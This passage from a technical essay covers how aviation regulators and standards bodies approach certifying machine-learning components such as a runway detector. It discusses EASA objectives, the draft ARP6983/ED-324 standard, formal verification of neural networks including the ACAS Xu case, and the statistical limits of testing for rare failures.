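| Data management | Gaps, wrong labels, leakage | Records of origin, label accuracy, coverage and independence | Faults in properties that nobody recorded |
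| Training and checks on the trained model | Overfitting, sensitivity to disturbances | Training records and results on separate test images | Chance regularities that the test images share |
| Implementation | Rounding, pruning, timing | Comparison of the trained model with the program on flight hardware | Any fault already in the trained model |
| Integration and service | Feedback, changes in the world | System tests and records from flights | Behaviour in situations that have not yet occurred |

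### Requirements and the operational design domain

EASA asks the applicant to write safety, security, functional, operational and interface requirements for the learned component. The operational requirements must cover how the system will detect unfamiliar inputs and departures from its domain, and what data it will record. Developers therefore have to plan for conditions outside the domain before they have a model.

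The applicant also lists the parameters of the component's operational design domain and, where possible, traces each one to the operating conditions of the larger system. This comparison could expose the gap in the first version of LARD, the image collection that covered only single-runway airports. If the landing system is meant for major airports, its operating conditions include parallel runways, which are missing from the detector's domain. But if neither list mentions the number of runways, the comparison will not expose the gap. EASA relies on subject matter experts to check whether the parameters are correct and complete.

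The component's domain can be narrower than the system's. Suppose the landing system must work in visibility down to 800 metres, but the detector performs well enough only above 1,500 metres. Developers can restrict the detector to visibility above 1,500 metres, and the landing system must then work without it in lower visibility. The dangerous behaviour remains in the model, but the system does not use the detector in the conditions where it occurs. Occasionally the component's domain is wider than the system's, because training on a wider range can improve performance near the limits.

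Some requirements, called derived requirements, arise from design choices during development. As in DO-178C, the applicant must report them to the people who assess safety. Suppose developers shrink each image to 128 pixels across to save computing time. If the camera has a 60° field of view, each pixel covers about 0.47°. A runway 45 metres wide spans only about 0.43° from 6 kilometres away, less than one pixel. Shrinking the images has therefore limited the detector's range, although it may look like a routine step in preparing data. Reporting it gives safety engineers a chance to notice the limit before training begins.

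### Data management

The applicant next sets requirements for the data, including their accuracy, resolution, origin, labelling, completeness and independence. For instance, a requirement that labels be accurate to 2 metres could expose the 8-metre offset in the earlier example if developers checked the labels against a ground survey. If they only checked that two labellers agreed, and both had used the same faulty map, the labels would pass.

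EASA also asks developers to document how they clean the data, because cleaning can introduce errors. Developers often replace a missing value with the average of the others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images have no visibility reading because the instrument fails in thick fog, and the average of the other readings is 8 kilometres. Inserting the average would record 100 foggy approaches as clear ones. The images would be unchanged, but the records would mislead anyone using them to check coverage. EASA asks for a mechanism to ensure that the data still meet their requirements after every such change.

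Completeness is the most demanding requirement. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps within the domain. One approach EASA suggests is to divide each parameter's range into intervals, which together split the domain into boxes. Developers then check how much data each box contains and how stable the model is there.

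The number of boxes grows quickly with each added parameter. The earlier list of eight parameters with five values each gave 390,625 combinations. EASA also recommends considering sensor parameters, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Adding these three with five intervals each gives 5¹¹ boxes, or almost 49 million. Many combinations may be impossible or irrelevant, and developers can exclude those if they can justify doing so. Empty boxes show where data are missing, but the detector may still fail under other conditions within a box that contains images.

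EASA expects to allow weaker data requirements for less critical components. Its example is letting the test set share an acceptable proportion of its data with the training and validation sets. This saves work but makes the test result less reliable. A detector that misses 10% of runways in new images and none in its training images, for instance, would have a measured miss rate of 8% if a fifth of the test images came from the training set. An applicant who uses this relaxation should at least report the score on the new images separately.

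### Training, conversion and service

During training, developers record the model's design and settings, then test the trained model for generalisation and robustness. Separate test images expose ordinary overfitting well. They are less useful in the earlier example of markings and lights, where two training runs produced detectors that both scored perfectly but relied on different cues. Developers could run both detectors on recordings from real flights and look for disagreements. This would not require labels, but it would require recordings in which only one of the two cues was visible.

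After engineers convert the model for the flight computer, they can run the original and converted versions on the same images and examine every difference in their outputs. This is one of the more dependable checks in the process because the original's outputs serve as the reference, so the images do not need labels. It can reveal where rounding has changed close decisions, if the images include some, but not faults in the original, which a faithful conversion preserves.

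Testing the whole landing system can expose delays and feedback. After delivery, developers look for drift, a growing difference between the conditions in service and those in the training data. EASA does not allow certified systems to learn in operation, so any correction requires a new model and a controlled change. The records help engineers correct behaviour that has already appeared, but they do not help the first aircraft to meet an unforeseen condition.

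### The draft standard

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing a standard for the whole industry since 2019. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The committee described the seventh draft to the FAA in August 2025, in the presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

The draft covers equipment on crewed and uncrewed aircraft and in air traffic management. The usual standards still apply at aircraft and system level, so the draft fills only the gap that machine learning creates.

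The first issue has three main limits, and the committee gave reasons for each:

| Limit | Reason |
|---|---|
| Assurance level C or below, or the air-traffic equivalents AL 3 and SWAL 2 | Guards against the uncertainties of a new technology |
| Models that do not change in service | Avoids the risks of learning during operation |
| Supervised learning only | Restricts the first issue to part of the technology; reinforcement learning and other methods are planned for the second |

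Information security and human factors are also outside its scope, although the committee has set up groups to study them.

The first limit could exclude the runway detector. Durand and colleagues assess a missed runway as only a level C failure. But if the functional hazard assessment classed a runway reported in the wrong place as hazardous, the detector would need level B and the manufacturer could not use the draft. The manufacturer would then have to design the landing system so that a wrong report from the detector had less severe consequences, or find another means of approval.

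According to the presentation, the draft takes a systematic approach to limiting development errors and unintended behaviours at system level. It relies heavily on performance, and the committee equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. It also holds that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

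The choice of thresholds is therefore critical. A detector that always misses one airport's pale runway can still meet an average threshold and so count as correct. A separate threshold for each type of runway surface would expose the problem, but only if someone had thought to list runway surface as a parameter.

SAE members submitted about 1,800 comments in the first ballot, which closed in April 2025. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026, but it missed the June date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples to help applicants apply the standard are due in June 2027, about six months after that target.

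### EASA's rules and proposals

EASA's concept papers are not binding, but EASA can make their objectives binding on a particular project through a special condition, an extra requirement for features that existing rules do not adequately cover. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition that supplements the rules for small aeroplanes, requires the applicant to show compliance with every applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper. EASA said it issued the condition because existing rules did not adequately cover explainability and ethics.

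The special condition lists "absence of 'unintended function'" among the challenges that the objectives address, and refers to developing guarantees of that absence. The 2024 concept paper includes the absence of "unintended behaviour" in a similar list. It has no separate objective for preventing such behaviour in the requirements and data stages, where many objectives contribute to prevention.

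EASA published the third issue in proposed form on 3 June 2026, and comments closed on 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, in which a program reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also adds Level 3 systems, which operate with little or no human involvement. These numbered levels describe how work is divided between people and machines and are separate from the lettered assurance levels. The runway detector is a Level 1 system because it assists a pilot who makes the decisions.

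*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters, reports that EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system, and aims instead to limit the uncertainty and manage what is left. The operational design domain serves as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers cannot trace an output to a rule, but they can show that it occurred under conditions the developers had declared and tested.

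Showing that an output falls inside the domain is weaker evidence than tracing a line of code to a requirement. The trace shows what the code is for, but an output inside the domain can still be wrong. For example, the detector might draw a runway outline around a warehouse roof on a clear day, which is inside the domain. The domain defines the conditions that engineers' evidence has to cover, but they still need other evidence that the detector behaves well in those conditions.

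The essay also describes a proposal to consider the lives a system might save. If an applicant shows that a system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions or below a set minimum. This could bring a useful system into service sooner. But an overall benefit does not make an unintended behaviour less severe, and a lower assurance level requires less work to find it. For example, even if a detector prevents ten bad approaches and causes only one, the one it causes still needs to be explained.

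EASA's formal rulemaking began with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as covering assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. In Level 2 systems, people and machines work as a team. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that the proposal specifically addresses unintended behaviour, along with uncertain outputs, changes in performance over time and inputs from outside the domain. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the methods for addressing these include controlled learning, performance and robustness checks, and continuous monitoring in service. Explanations should also help operators understand the system's limits and intervene.

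The public comment period ended in March 2026. On 10 September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) acknowledged that refining requirements step by step may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour. It suggested that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage unexpected behaviour after deployment. EASA therefore does not assume that development will have removed all such behaviour.

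### Meeting the existing objectives at level D

Some applicants may not need a new standard. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) concluded that, as with their sign reader, a neural network could meet all the existing objectives using standard methods, under certain assumptions. They considered level D, where a failure has only minor effects.

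They assumed that the network is trained by supervised learning and does not change in service, and that DO-178C applies unmodified to the ordinary software around it. Their most important assumption is that training belongs to the development of the system, before software development begins. Software engineers then receive the finished network as a set of low-level requirements, because its arithmetic is detailed enough to turn directly into code. The requirements used to develop the network serve as the high-level requirements. Engineers write these in ordinary text, so reviewers can read them and testers can write tests from them.

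The network still poses the familiar problems of traceability, code coverage and review. In Dmitriev and colleagues' arrangement, all three concern low-level requirements or code structure, for which DO-178C sets no objectives at level D. The applicant still has to show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements, handles abnormal inputs and runs on the intended computer.

The same network with the same weights could pass or fail at level D, depending on how the applicant classifies the weights and therefore which part of DO-178C applies. The standard allows a program to read settings from a separate file, such as a configuration table, but requires the file to be correct and complete even at level D. If engineers stored the weights as such a file, they would have to verify all the behaviour that results from it. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large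 network, so they ruled out that arrangement.

The argument has precedent, because engineers already develop software from executable models in this way, and a supplement to DO-178C describes the practice. Level D also requires little knowledge of any program's internals, because the consequences of failure are small. But the result shows that a network can satisfy the existing rules without anyone having shown that it contains nothing unintended. The objectives in the standard for developing systems treat each component as a black box, so at level D neither that standard nor DO-178C requires anyone to explain what the weights do.

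All three problems arise again at level C. Dmitriev and colleagues suggest that running the network on test data could meet most of the objectives for checking low-level requirements, but say this would not solve the traceability and coverage problems.

### Objectives that are hard or impossible to verify

*Formulating an Engineering Framework* accepts the general shape of the W but reports the criticism that developers can verify some of EASA's objectives only empirically and others not at all. It attributes the criticism to De Grancey, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2024), who tried to apply the objectives to a fairly simple task in *On the Feasibility of EASA Learning Assurance Objectives for Machine Learning Components*.

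De Grancey and colleagues considered a neural network that reproduces the International Geomagnetic Reference Field, a mathematical model of the Earth's magnetic field. This should be a favourable case, because the inputs are a few numbers instead of thousands of pixels, and the mathematical model gives the right answer for any place and date, so developers can generate as many correctly labelled examples as they like. They still found ambiguous definitions, prohibitive computing demands and very limited theoretical guarantees. A runway detector has more inputs and no formula for the right answer, so meeting the same objectives would probably be harder.

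A textbook calculation shows why theoretical guarantees are so limited. Suppose training selects one model out of N possible models, using n independent images. With 95% confidence, the model's true error rate exceeds its error rate on those images by no more than

√((ln N + ln 20) / 2n)

A small network might have a million 32-bit weights. It then has N = 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln N is about 22 million. With 100,000 training images, the limit is about 10.5. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the guarantee is true but useless. To bring the limit down to 0.01, developers would need about 110 billion images.

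If the developers instead test the finished model on images not used in its development, N is 1 because they are judging only one model. With 10,000 such images, the limit is about 0.012. This result is useful, but it is empirical and depends on how well the test images represent those encountered in service. More refined theory can improve on the first calculation, but the MLEAP project found the available bounds inconclusive for deep networks.

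Measurement cannot settle other objectives, such as whether the list of domain parameters is complete. Experts can report that they found nothing missing, but nobody has a full list to check it against. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) makes a related complaint, noting that neither the draft standard nor NPA 2025-07 sets a criterion for the completeness of the documents that govern an AI system.

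That analysis also argues that conventional traceability fails because a learned system may give different outputs for the same input. A frozen detector with fixed arithmetic gives the same output each time, but tracing its behaviour to the requirements is still difficult because they do not determine what that output will be.

### Proportionate rigour

In its 2025 presentation, the committee replied that rigour should be proportionate to the effect on safety. It excludes functions above level C, does not allow models to change in service, and varies the objectives and evidence with the severity of failure. EASA similarly told Halldale that its proposal deliberately restricts how critical AI systems can be at first, to keep innovation within manageable limits. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance also takes an incremental approach and distinguishes frozen systems from those that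 continue to learn.

Restricting a new technology to less critical functions limits the harm from whatever engineers have missed and lets them gain experience with it. This is a good reason not to demand perfect verification before allowing any use. If a level C detector turns out to miss pale runways, the aircraft should lose some of its safety margin but not crash.

However, the reply depends on the functional hazard assessment judging the consequences correctly. If engineers overestimate how often pilots will notice a wrong outline, and so class it as only major, the component receives too little scrutiny and the limit at level C does not keep it out of a dangerous role.

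The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that authorities should certify AI systems to the same standards as other aircraft systems, and that black boxes are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. Proportionality is compatible with the first demand, because conventional software also faces fewer objectives at lower levels. But if "black box" means a system whose decisions nobody can trace step by step to requirements, the second demand would exclude most neural networks, including many that the draft standard is meant to admit.

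Proportionate rigour also requires someone to decide how much evidence is enough at each level. In NASA's 2024 recommendations, written partly to inform the FAA, Agogino and colleagues call for evidence about requirements, model design, performance, implementation and integration, and about the checks made on each of these. They also distinguish evidence that a component does its job correctly from evidence that it does not contribute to aircraft failures. But they state that their recommendations are not comprehensive, and they leave open how to determine criticality and how much evidence is sufficient for a given criticality.

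## What mathematical proof can show about a finished model

The evidence that Agogino and colleagues recommend includes formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system has a stated property. Unlike any set of test images, a proof about a finished network covers every input in a chosen range, including inputs nobody thought of. For example, the three-unit network described earlier passed ten tests but gave the wrong output at x = 5. A verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, would have exposed the fault even if nobody had suspected that 5 was special.

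### How a verifier works

Engineers give the verifier the network with its final weights, a region of inputs and a forbidden output. For the three-unit network, the region could be every number from 0 to 10, including fractions, and the forbidden output could be anything above 0.5. The verifier then searches the region for an input that produces a forbidden output. If it finds one, engineers can confirm this counterexample by running the network on it. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved that the network never produces a forbidden output in that region. If it runs out of time, it has neither proved nor disproved this.

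Many verifiers work by calculating bounds. Suppose a network receives an aircraft's sideways offset x from the runway centre line, between −10 metres (left) and 10 metres (right). It has to return the distance from the centre line, whichever side the aircraft is on:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

At x = −4, the first unit returns 0 and the second returns 4, so the output is 4. The output cannot exceed 10. Suppose engineers forbid any output above 15 and run the verifier to check this limit.

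With interval bounds, the verifier calculates the lowest and highest value of each unit separately, then adds them. Each unit can return anything from 0 to 10, so the calculated range for the output is 0 to 20, and the verifier cannot rule out an output above 15. This is a false alarm, because the calculation ignores the connection between the units. An output of 20 would require x to be 10 and −10 at the same time.

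It can remove the false alarm by splitting the region at 0:

| Region | First unit | Second unit | Calculated output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 20 |
| −10 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 | 0 to 10 |

The two halves cover the whole region, and neither allows an output above 10, so the property holds. Splitting takes much more computation in larger networks because each unit can be on or off, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking such properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

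Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. Between −10 and 10, ReLU(x) never exceeds (x + 10)/2, the straight line joining its values at the two ends, and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (10 − x)/2. Adding these two limits cancels x and gives 10, so the verifier proves the property without splitting. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that the best tools now combine bounds of this type with splitting.

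Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, instead treats the value entering each unit and the value leaving it as separate unknowns, which may temporarily break the ReLU rule. It then repairs these violations one by one, and splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases only after several repairs to it. Katz and colleagues found that Reluplex often had to split only about a tenth of the units.

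### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on early prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the drone collision-avoidance system. The original design used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified flight hardware. The 45 networks that could replace it need less than 3 megabytes.

Each network covers one of five previous commands and one of nine values for the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It uses 300 units to calculate a score for each of five commands, where a lower score is better. The commands are "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, and weak (1.5° per second) or strong (3° per second) turns to the left or right.

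Earlier evaluation had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient, because a network can misbehave at points between the simulated ones. They wrote ten properties and checked each on the networks to which it applied. These five show the range of results:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
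| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst command | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the command is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| If vertical separation is large, the command is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| If vertical separation is large and the last command was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

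Reluplex proved the other five properties for every network checked.

A verifier can find a mismatch between a network and a property, but engineers have to decide which one is wrong. The two violated properties led to different decisions. The violation after a "weak left" command was a disagreement with the original table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the developers planned to retrain the network. But the developers accepted the behaviour of the 35 networks that sometimes ranked "clear of conflict" as the worst command. These networks strongly favour repeating the previous command, even when the intruder is far away, and the property was too strict.

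A proved property may also guarantee less than it seems to. The property about an intruder straight ahead covers distances of 457 to 549 metres, bearings within about 3.4° of straight ahead, and speeds above 290 metres per second for both aircraft. The aircraft would meet in less than a second, and in that time a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by only about 7 metres. The proof therefore guarantees that the network commands a turn, but not that the turn prevents a collision. The proof also covers heading differences from head-on in only one direction, up to 2.4°.

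### Checking whole encounters

To find out whether the commands prevent collisions, engineers have to include the aircraft's movement. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) does this by working backwards from near mid-air collisions, which it defines as two aircraft coming within 152 metres horizontally with no vertical separation.

They divided all possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading, previous command and whether the aircraft were changing height relative to each other. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks to see which of those positions would produce the command needed to reach the collision. They repeated this, going back one second at a time. If they could trace a path back to a point more than 18.5 kilometres away, where the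 system is not yet active, they had found a complete encounter ending in a collision.

To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. Whenever they found a collision in this rounded system, they replayed the encounter without rounding. If the original system avoided the collision, they used finer rounding and searched again.

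Bak and Tran assumed that the sensors were perfect, the drone obeyed every command immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. Even with these favourable assumptions, they found collisions in the original system, usually within a minute. In one case, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. The jump in the angle input described earlier came from another of these cases.

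The method also proved that, in part of the operating range, the rounded system never allows a collision. The proof covers drone speeds of 305 to 366 metres per second and all the intruder speeds considered. Checking this took about 32 minutes. Bak and Tran found a collision in the original system with the drone flying slightly slower, at 294 metres per second.

A manufacturer could rely on this proof only if it installed the rounding step in the aircraft, because the proof does not apply to the original networks. Bak and Tran also checked for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at their maximum speeds can cross the collision zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran suggest a way to extend the analysis to continuous time.

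They also compared their search with random simulation. Simulations with both aircraft at the same height produced about 17 collisions on average per 1.5 million encounters. Across 150 million such encounters, the drone's highest speed in any collision was 138 metres per second, but the backward search found a collision with the drone flying at 269 metres per second.

### The EASA and Collins Aerospace project

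In April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace published the results of ForMuLA, a joint project on using formal methods for learning assurance. Their example was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last, so that ground crews can plan maintenance.

Collins also provided similar networks for the verification competition. Kaulen and colleagues describe three types of property for them. Robustness properties limit how far the estimate may move when some sensor readings change by 5% to 40%. Monotonicity properties require the estimate to move in a consistent direction as a reading changes. For example, stronger vibration should not lead to a longer predicted life. Range properties require the estimate to stay within stated limits whenever the inputs are within theirs. The robustness and monotonicity properties apply only around points from the test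 data, so proving them at a hundred points leaves the inputs between those points unchecked.

EASA concluded that formal methods could help applicants show stability, robustness and intended behaviour under several objectives in its concept paper, but acknowledged that the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs. The Collins networks have 400 to 800 inputs, whereas a 128-by-128-pixel colour image has 49,152.

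### How far verifiers reach today

Seven tools completed the 2025 competition, which had 25 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main track, proving 1,493 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,082. ACAS Xu is still one of the problem sets, and the tools have 116 seconds to solve each problem. On the first property in the table above, Reluplex had taken an average of 2.7 hours for each network it solved.

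The networks in the competition range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size is a poor guide to difficulty because the input regions for image networks are usually tiny. In one set of problems, each colour value in a small photograph may change by one brightness level out of 255. In another, a camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that an aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second covers in about a seventh of a microsecond.

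One problem set uses a simplified object detector with images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to be proved is that at least one box still identifies the object when the image changes slightly. A detector with this property could still add a false box elsewhere. For the runway detector, engineers would need to prove a separate property to rule out a second, imaginary runway.

Research on larger image networks continues. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, a type widely used for images.

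Verifiers can also give wrong answers. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that they could not fully guarantee the results. In the main track of the 2025 competition, under the stricter scoring, three tools gave 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool that relies on sampling accounted for 55 of them. Some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded differently. Engineers would therefore need to verify the network with the flight computer's arithmetic. Kaulen and colleagues' long-term goal is to require tools to produce proofs that other programs can check.

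### No formula for a runway

In ACAS Xu, "the intruder is straight ahead" translates directly into limits on five numbers. "The image contains a runway" has no such translation, because no formula defines which combinations of pixels form a runway. This is why engineers use a learned detector.

Engineers can start from a photograph with a known answer, called its label, and try to prove that a runway detector gives the right answer for every image within a small range of changes. If each colour value in an image of 128 by 128 pixels may rise or fall by one level, that range can contain 3⁴⁹¹⁵² images, a number with more than 23,000 digits. Proving that the detector is right for all of them is an achievement, but they all look almost identical to the original photograph, and none shows the same runway under snow or another airport's runway. The proof also depends on the label. If the label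 places the near end of the runway 8 metres too close, engineers may prove that the detector repeats this error for every image in the range.

Another approach replaces the camera with a second network that generates images. One set of competition problems uses this for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. The generator receives the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the environment, and produces the image for the steering network. Engineers join the two networks, so the verifier handles four inputs instead of thousands of pixels.

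This lets engineers ask useful questions about a whole range of positions, but the answers apply only to images that the generator can produce. If its developers trained it without pictures of wet concrete, it may never produce one, and a proof about the joined networks would then not cover wet concrete. Engineers would have to show that the generator represents the real camera well, which is much the same problem as showing that a set of training images is complete.

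NASA researchers have tried to infer a network's properties from the network itself. Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* describes Prophecy, a tool that infers likely rules of the form "if the input meets this condition, the output will be that" and then tries to prove them. This could give engineers a clearer description of what a network does. They would still have to judge whether each rule is desirable, because a network can consistently follow a bad rule, such as reporting a runway whenever it sees a striped roof.

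### What exactly a proof covers

A proof about a network has the form

for every x in R, N(x) is not in F

where R is the region of inputs, N is the network and F is the set of forbidden outputs. If the proof is sound, the network has no exceptions inside R, however strange or rare the input. Engineers do not need to know what might trigger the forbidden output or how often the trigger occurs, so they do not need a failure-rate estimate for that behaviour.

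The guarantee covers only inputs in R and rules out only the outputs in F. If F contains only missed runways, the detector may still report a runway in the wrong place. The proof applies to N with its current weights, so a retrained network needs a new proof. A proof about whole encounters also depends on a model of the surroundings. Bak and Tran's proof, for instance, would not cover an intruder that turns.

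To rule out all unintended behaviour, engineers would need properties that specify the acceptable outputs for every input in the operational design domain. They can use the original table as a reference for ACAS Xu, but they have only separate requirements and labelled examples for the runway detector.

Some useful properties do not depend on recognising a runway. Engineers might forbid the detector to report a runway whose far end is closer to the aircraft than its near end, whatever the image shows. This would exclude one kind of nonsensical output, but the detector could still report a false runway with plausible corners on a warehouse roof.

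### If proofs become cheap

A supporter of formal methods could reply that these limits exist partly because proofs take so much work, and that the work required is falling quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that had previously taken experts years.

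*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes proofs that the tested programs finish normally, without crashing or misusing memory. The proofs cover inputs of less than 64 megabytes on a modelled processor and operating system. The Russian technology news site OpenNET (2026) reports that researchers converted existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to provoke crashes, into formal specifications. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software follows its published standard.

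This progress could help engineers prove that the code running the detector never reads the wrong part of memory and that it performs exactly the arithmetic defined by the network. Both guarantees are valuable and start from a clear specification, but neither would show whether the weights make the network recognise runways correctly.

Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, points out that engineers must identify a property before they can verify it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. They write for a company that sells verification services, so they have little reason to understate what proofs can do.

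Faster proofs would still let engineers check thousands of properties instead of ten, and an AI system could suggest many of them. Checking some of these would probably reveal behaviour nobody had considered. Engineers would then have to decide, as they did with the 35 ACAS Xu networks, whether the behaviour or the property was wrong. For the runway detector, they would often have to look at the image to decide.

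## What testing can show about rare behaviour

Unlike a proof about a network, statistical testing doesn't require engineers to name the property and the range of inputs in advance. Testers run the detector in realistic conditions and count all its failures, including kinds that nobody thought of. But this shows only how often failures are likely to happen, and estimating that for rare failures takes an enormous number of tests.

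### Counting failure-free trials

If a detector fails independently on each approach with probability p, the chance that it completes n approaches without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p × n is about 3. Testers who see no failures in n approaches can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

The 95% figure means that a detector with a failure rate above 3/n would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that the detector has a 95% probability of meeting the limit, because that probability would also depend on what engineers knew beforehand.

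| Target failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft in continuous flight | 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 10 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 1,000 years |

In their example, Durand and colleagues allow a runway detector to miss one runway in 10,000 approaches, so testers would need 30,000 approaches without a miss. An airline could realistically collect that many. Durand and colleagues report that the cargo airline run by Xwing, where two of them worked, made more than 400 flights a week. If the detector ran in the background on each flight, with its output hidden from the pilot, the airline would reach 30,000 approaches in about 75 weeks.

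A detector ten times better than required can also fail the test, because it has a 26% chance of at least one miss in 30,000 approaches. After one miss, testers need about 47,000 approaches in total to support the same claim, which would take this airline more than two years. If the developers retrain the detector to correct the miss, the count starts again because the model is new.

### What counts as one trial

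At ten images a second, a detector processes 36,000 images an hour. If errors in different images were independent, a target of one failure in 100,000 hours would allow about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ errors per image, and a target of one in a billion hours would allow 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Under that assumption, testers would need about 11 billion correct images to demonstrate the first of these error rates. A computer processing 1,000 images a second could process them in about four months, compared with 34 years of flying.

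Counting each image as a separate trial overstates the evidence, because errors tend to repeat from image to image on the same approach, for example when the runway is pale. As a result, 1,200 images from a two-minute approach may provide little more evidence than a single trial.

Durand and colleagues' test set had 3,488 real images from only nine flights. Suppose a detector made no mistakes on them. The upper limit on its error rate would be about 0.09% if every image were an independent trial, but 28% if each flight were one trial. The right limit lies somewhere between these, and the number of images alone is not enough to determine it.

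The same problem arises in cars. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, treat each decision by a car's safety monitor as one trial, but acknowledge that successive decisions may be linked, so treating them as independent is at best an approximation.

### Hoeffding's bound and generalisation bounds

If a detector makes some errors during testing, testers need to know how far its measured error rate may be from the true one. Hoeffding's bound answers this for n independent tests. The chance that the two rates differ by ε or more is at most

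2e^(−2nε²)

For a difference of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and a chance of 5%, n is ln 40 / (2 × 0.01²), or 18,445 tests.

Hoeffding's bound holds whatever the true error rate is, which makes it loose when errors are rare. After 300,000 tests with no failures, the one-sided version gives an upper limit of 0.22% on the error rate, while the rule of three gives 0.001%. Reaching 0.001% with Hoeffding's bound would take 15 billion tests.

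A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. The earlier calculation, which applied Hoeffding's bound to every model that training could have produced, gave a useless limit for a network with a million weights. For a smaller model, with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each and ten million independent training images, the same calculation gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 1.7 percentage points above the training error rate.

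EASA and Daedalean classified the available generalisation bounds in their first joint project, and the MLEAP team later updated the classification and tried several bounds on aviation models. According to EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, bounds that are inconclusive for deep networks can be precise for moderately sized ones. For some measures based on the size of the weights, a better score tended to go with worse performance on new data.

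Testing the finished model on separate images avoids this difficulty, as long as the test results do not influence which model the developers choose. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the test set may invalidate the guarantee unless developers control the process carefully. With 10,000 test images, the margin calculated earlier for a single model was about 1.2 percentage points. If developers test 100 models and keep the best, the margin grows to almost 2 points. If they redesign the model after each result, they cannot say in advance how many models they are choosing from, so neither margin applies.

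### Two arguments from 1993

Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing could not demonstrate the failure rates required of the most critical software. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once in ten billion hours, so even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

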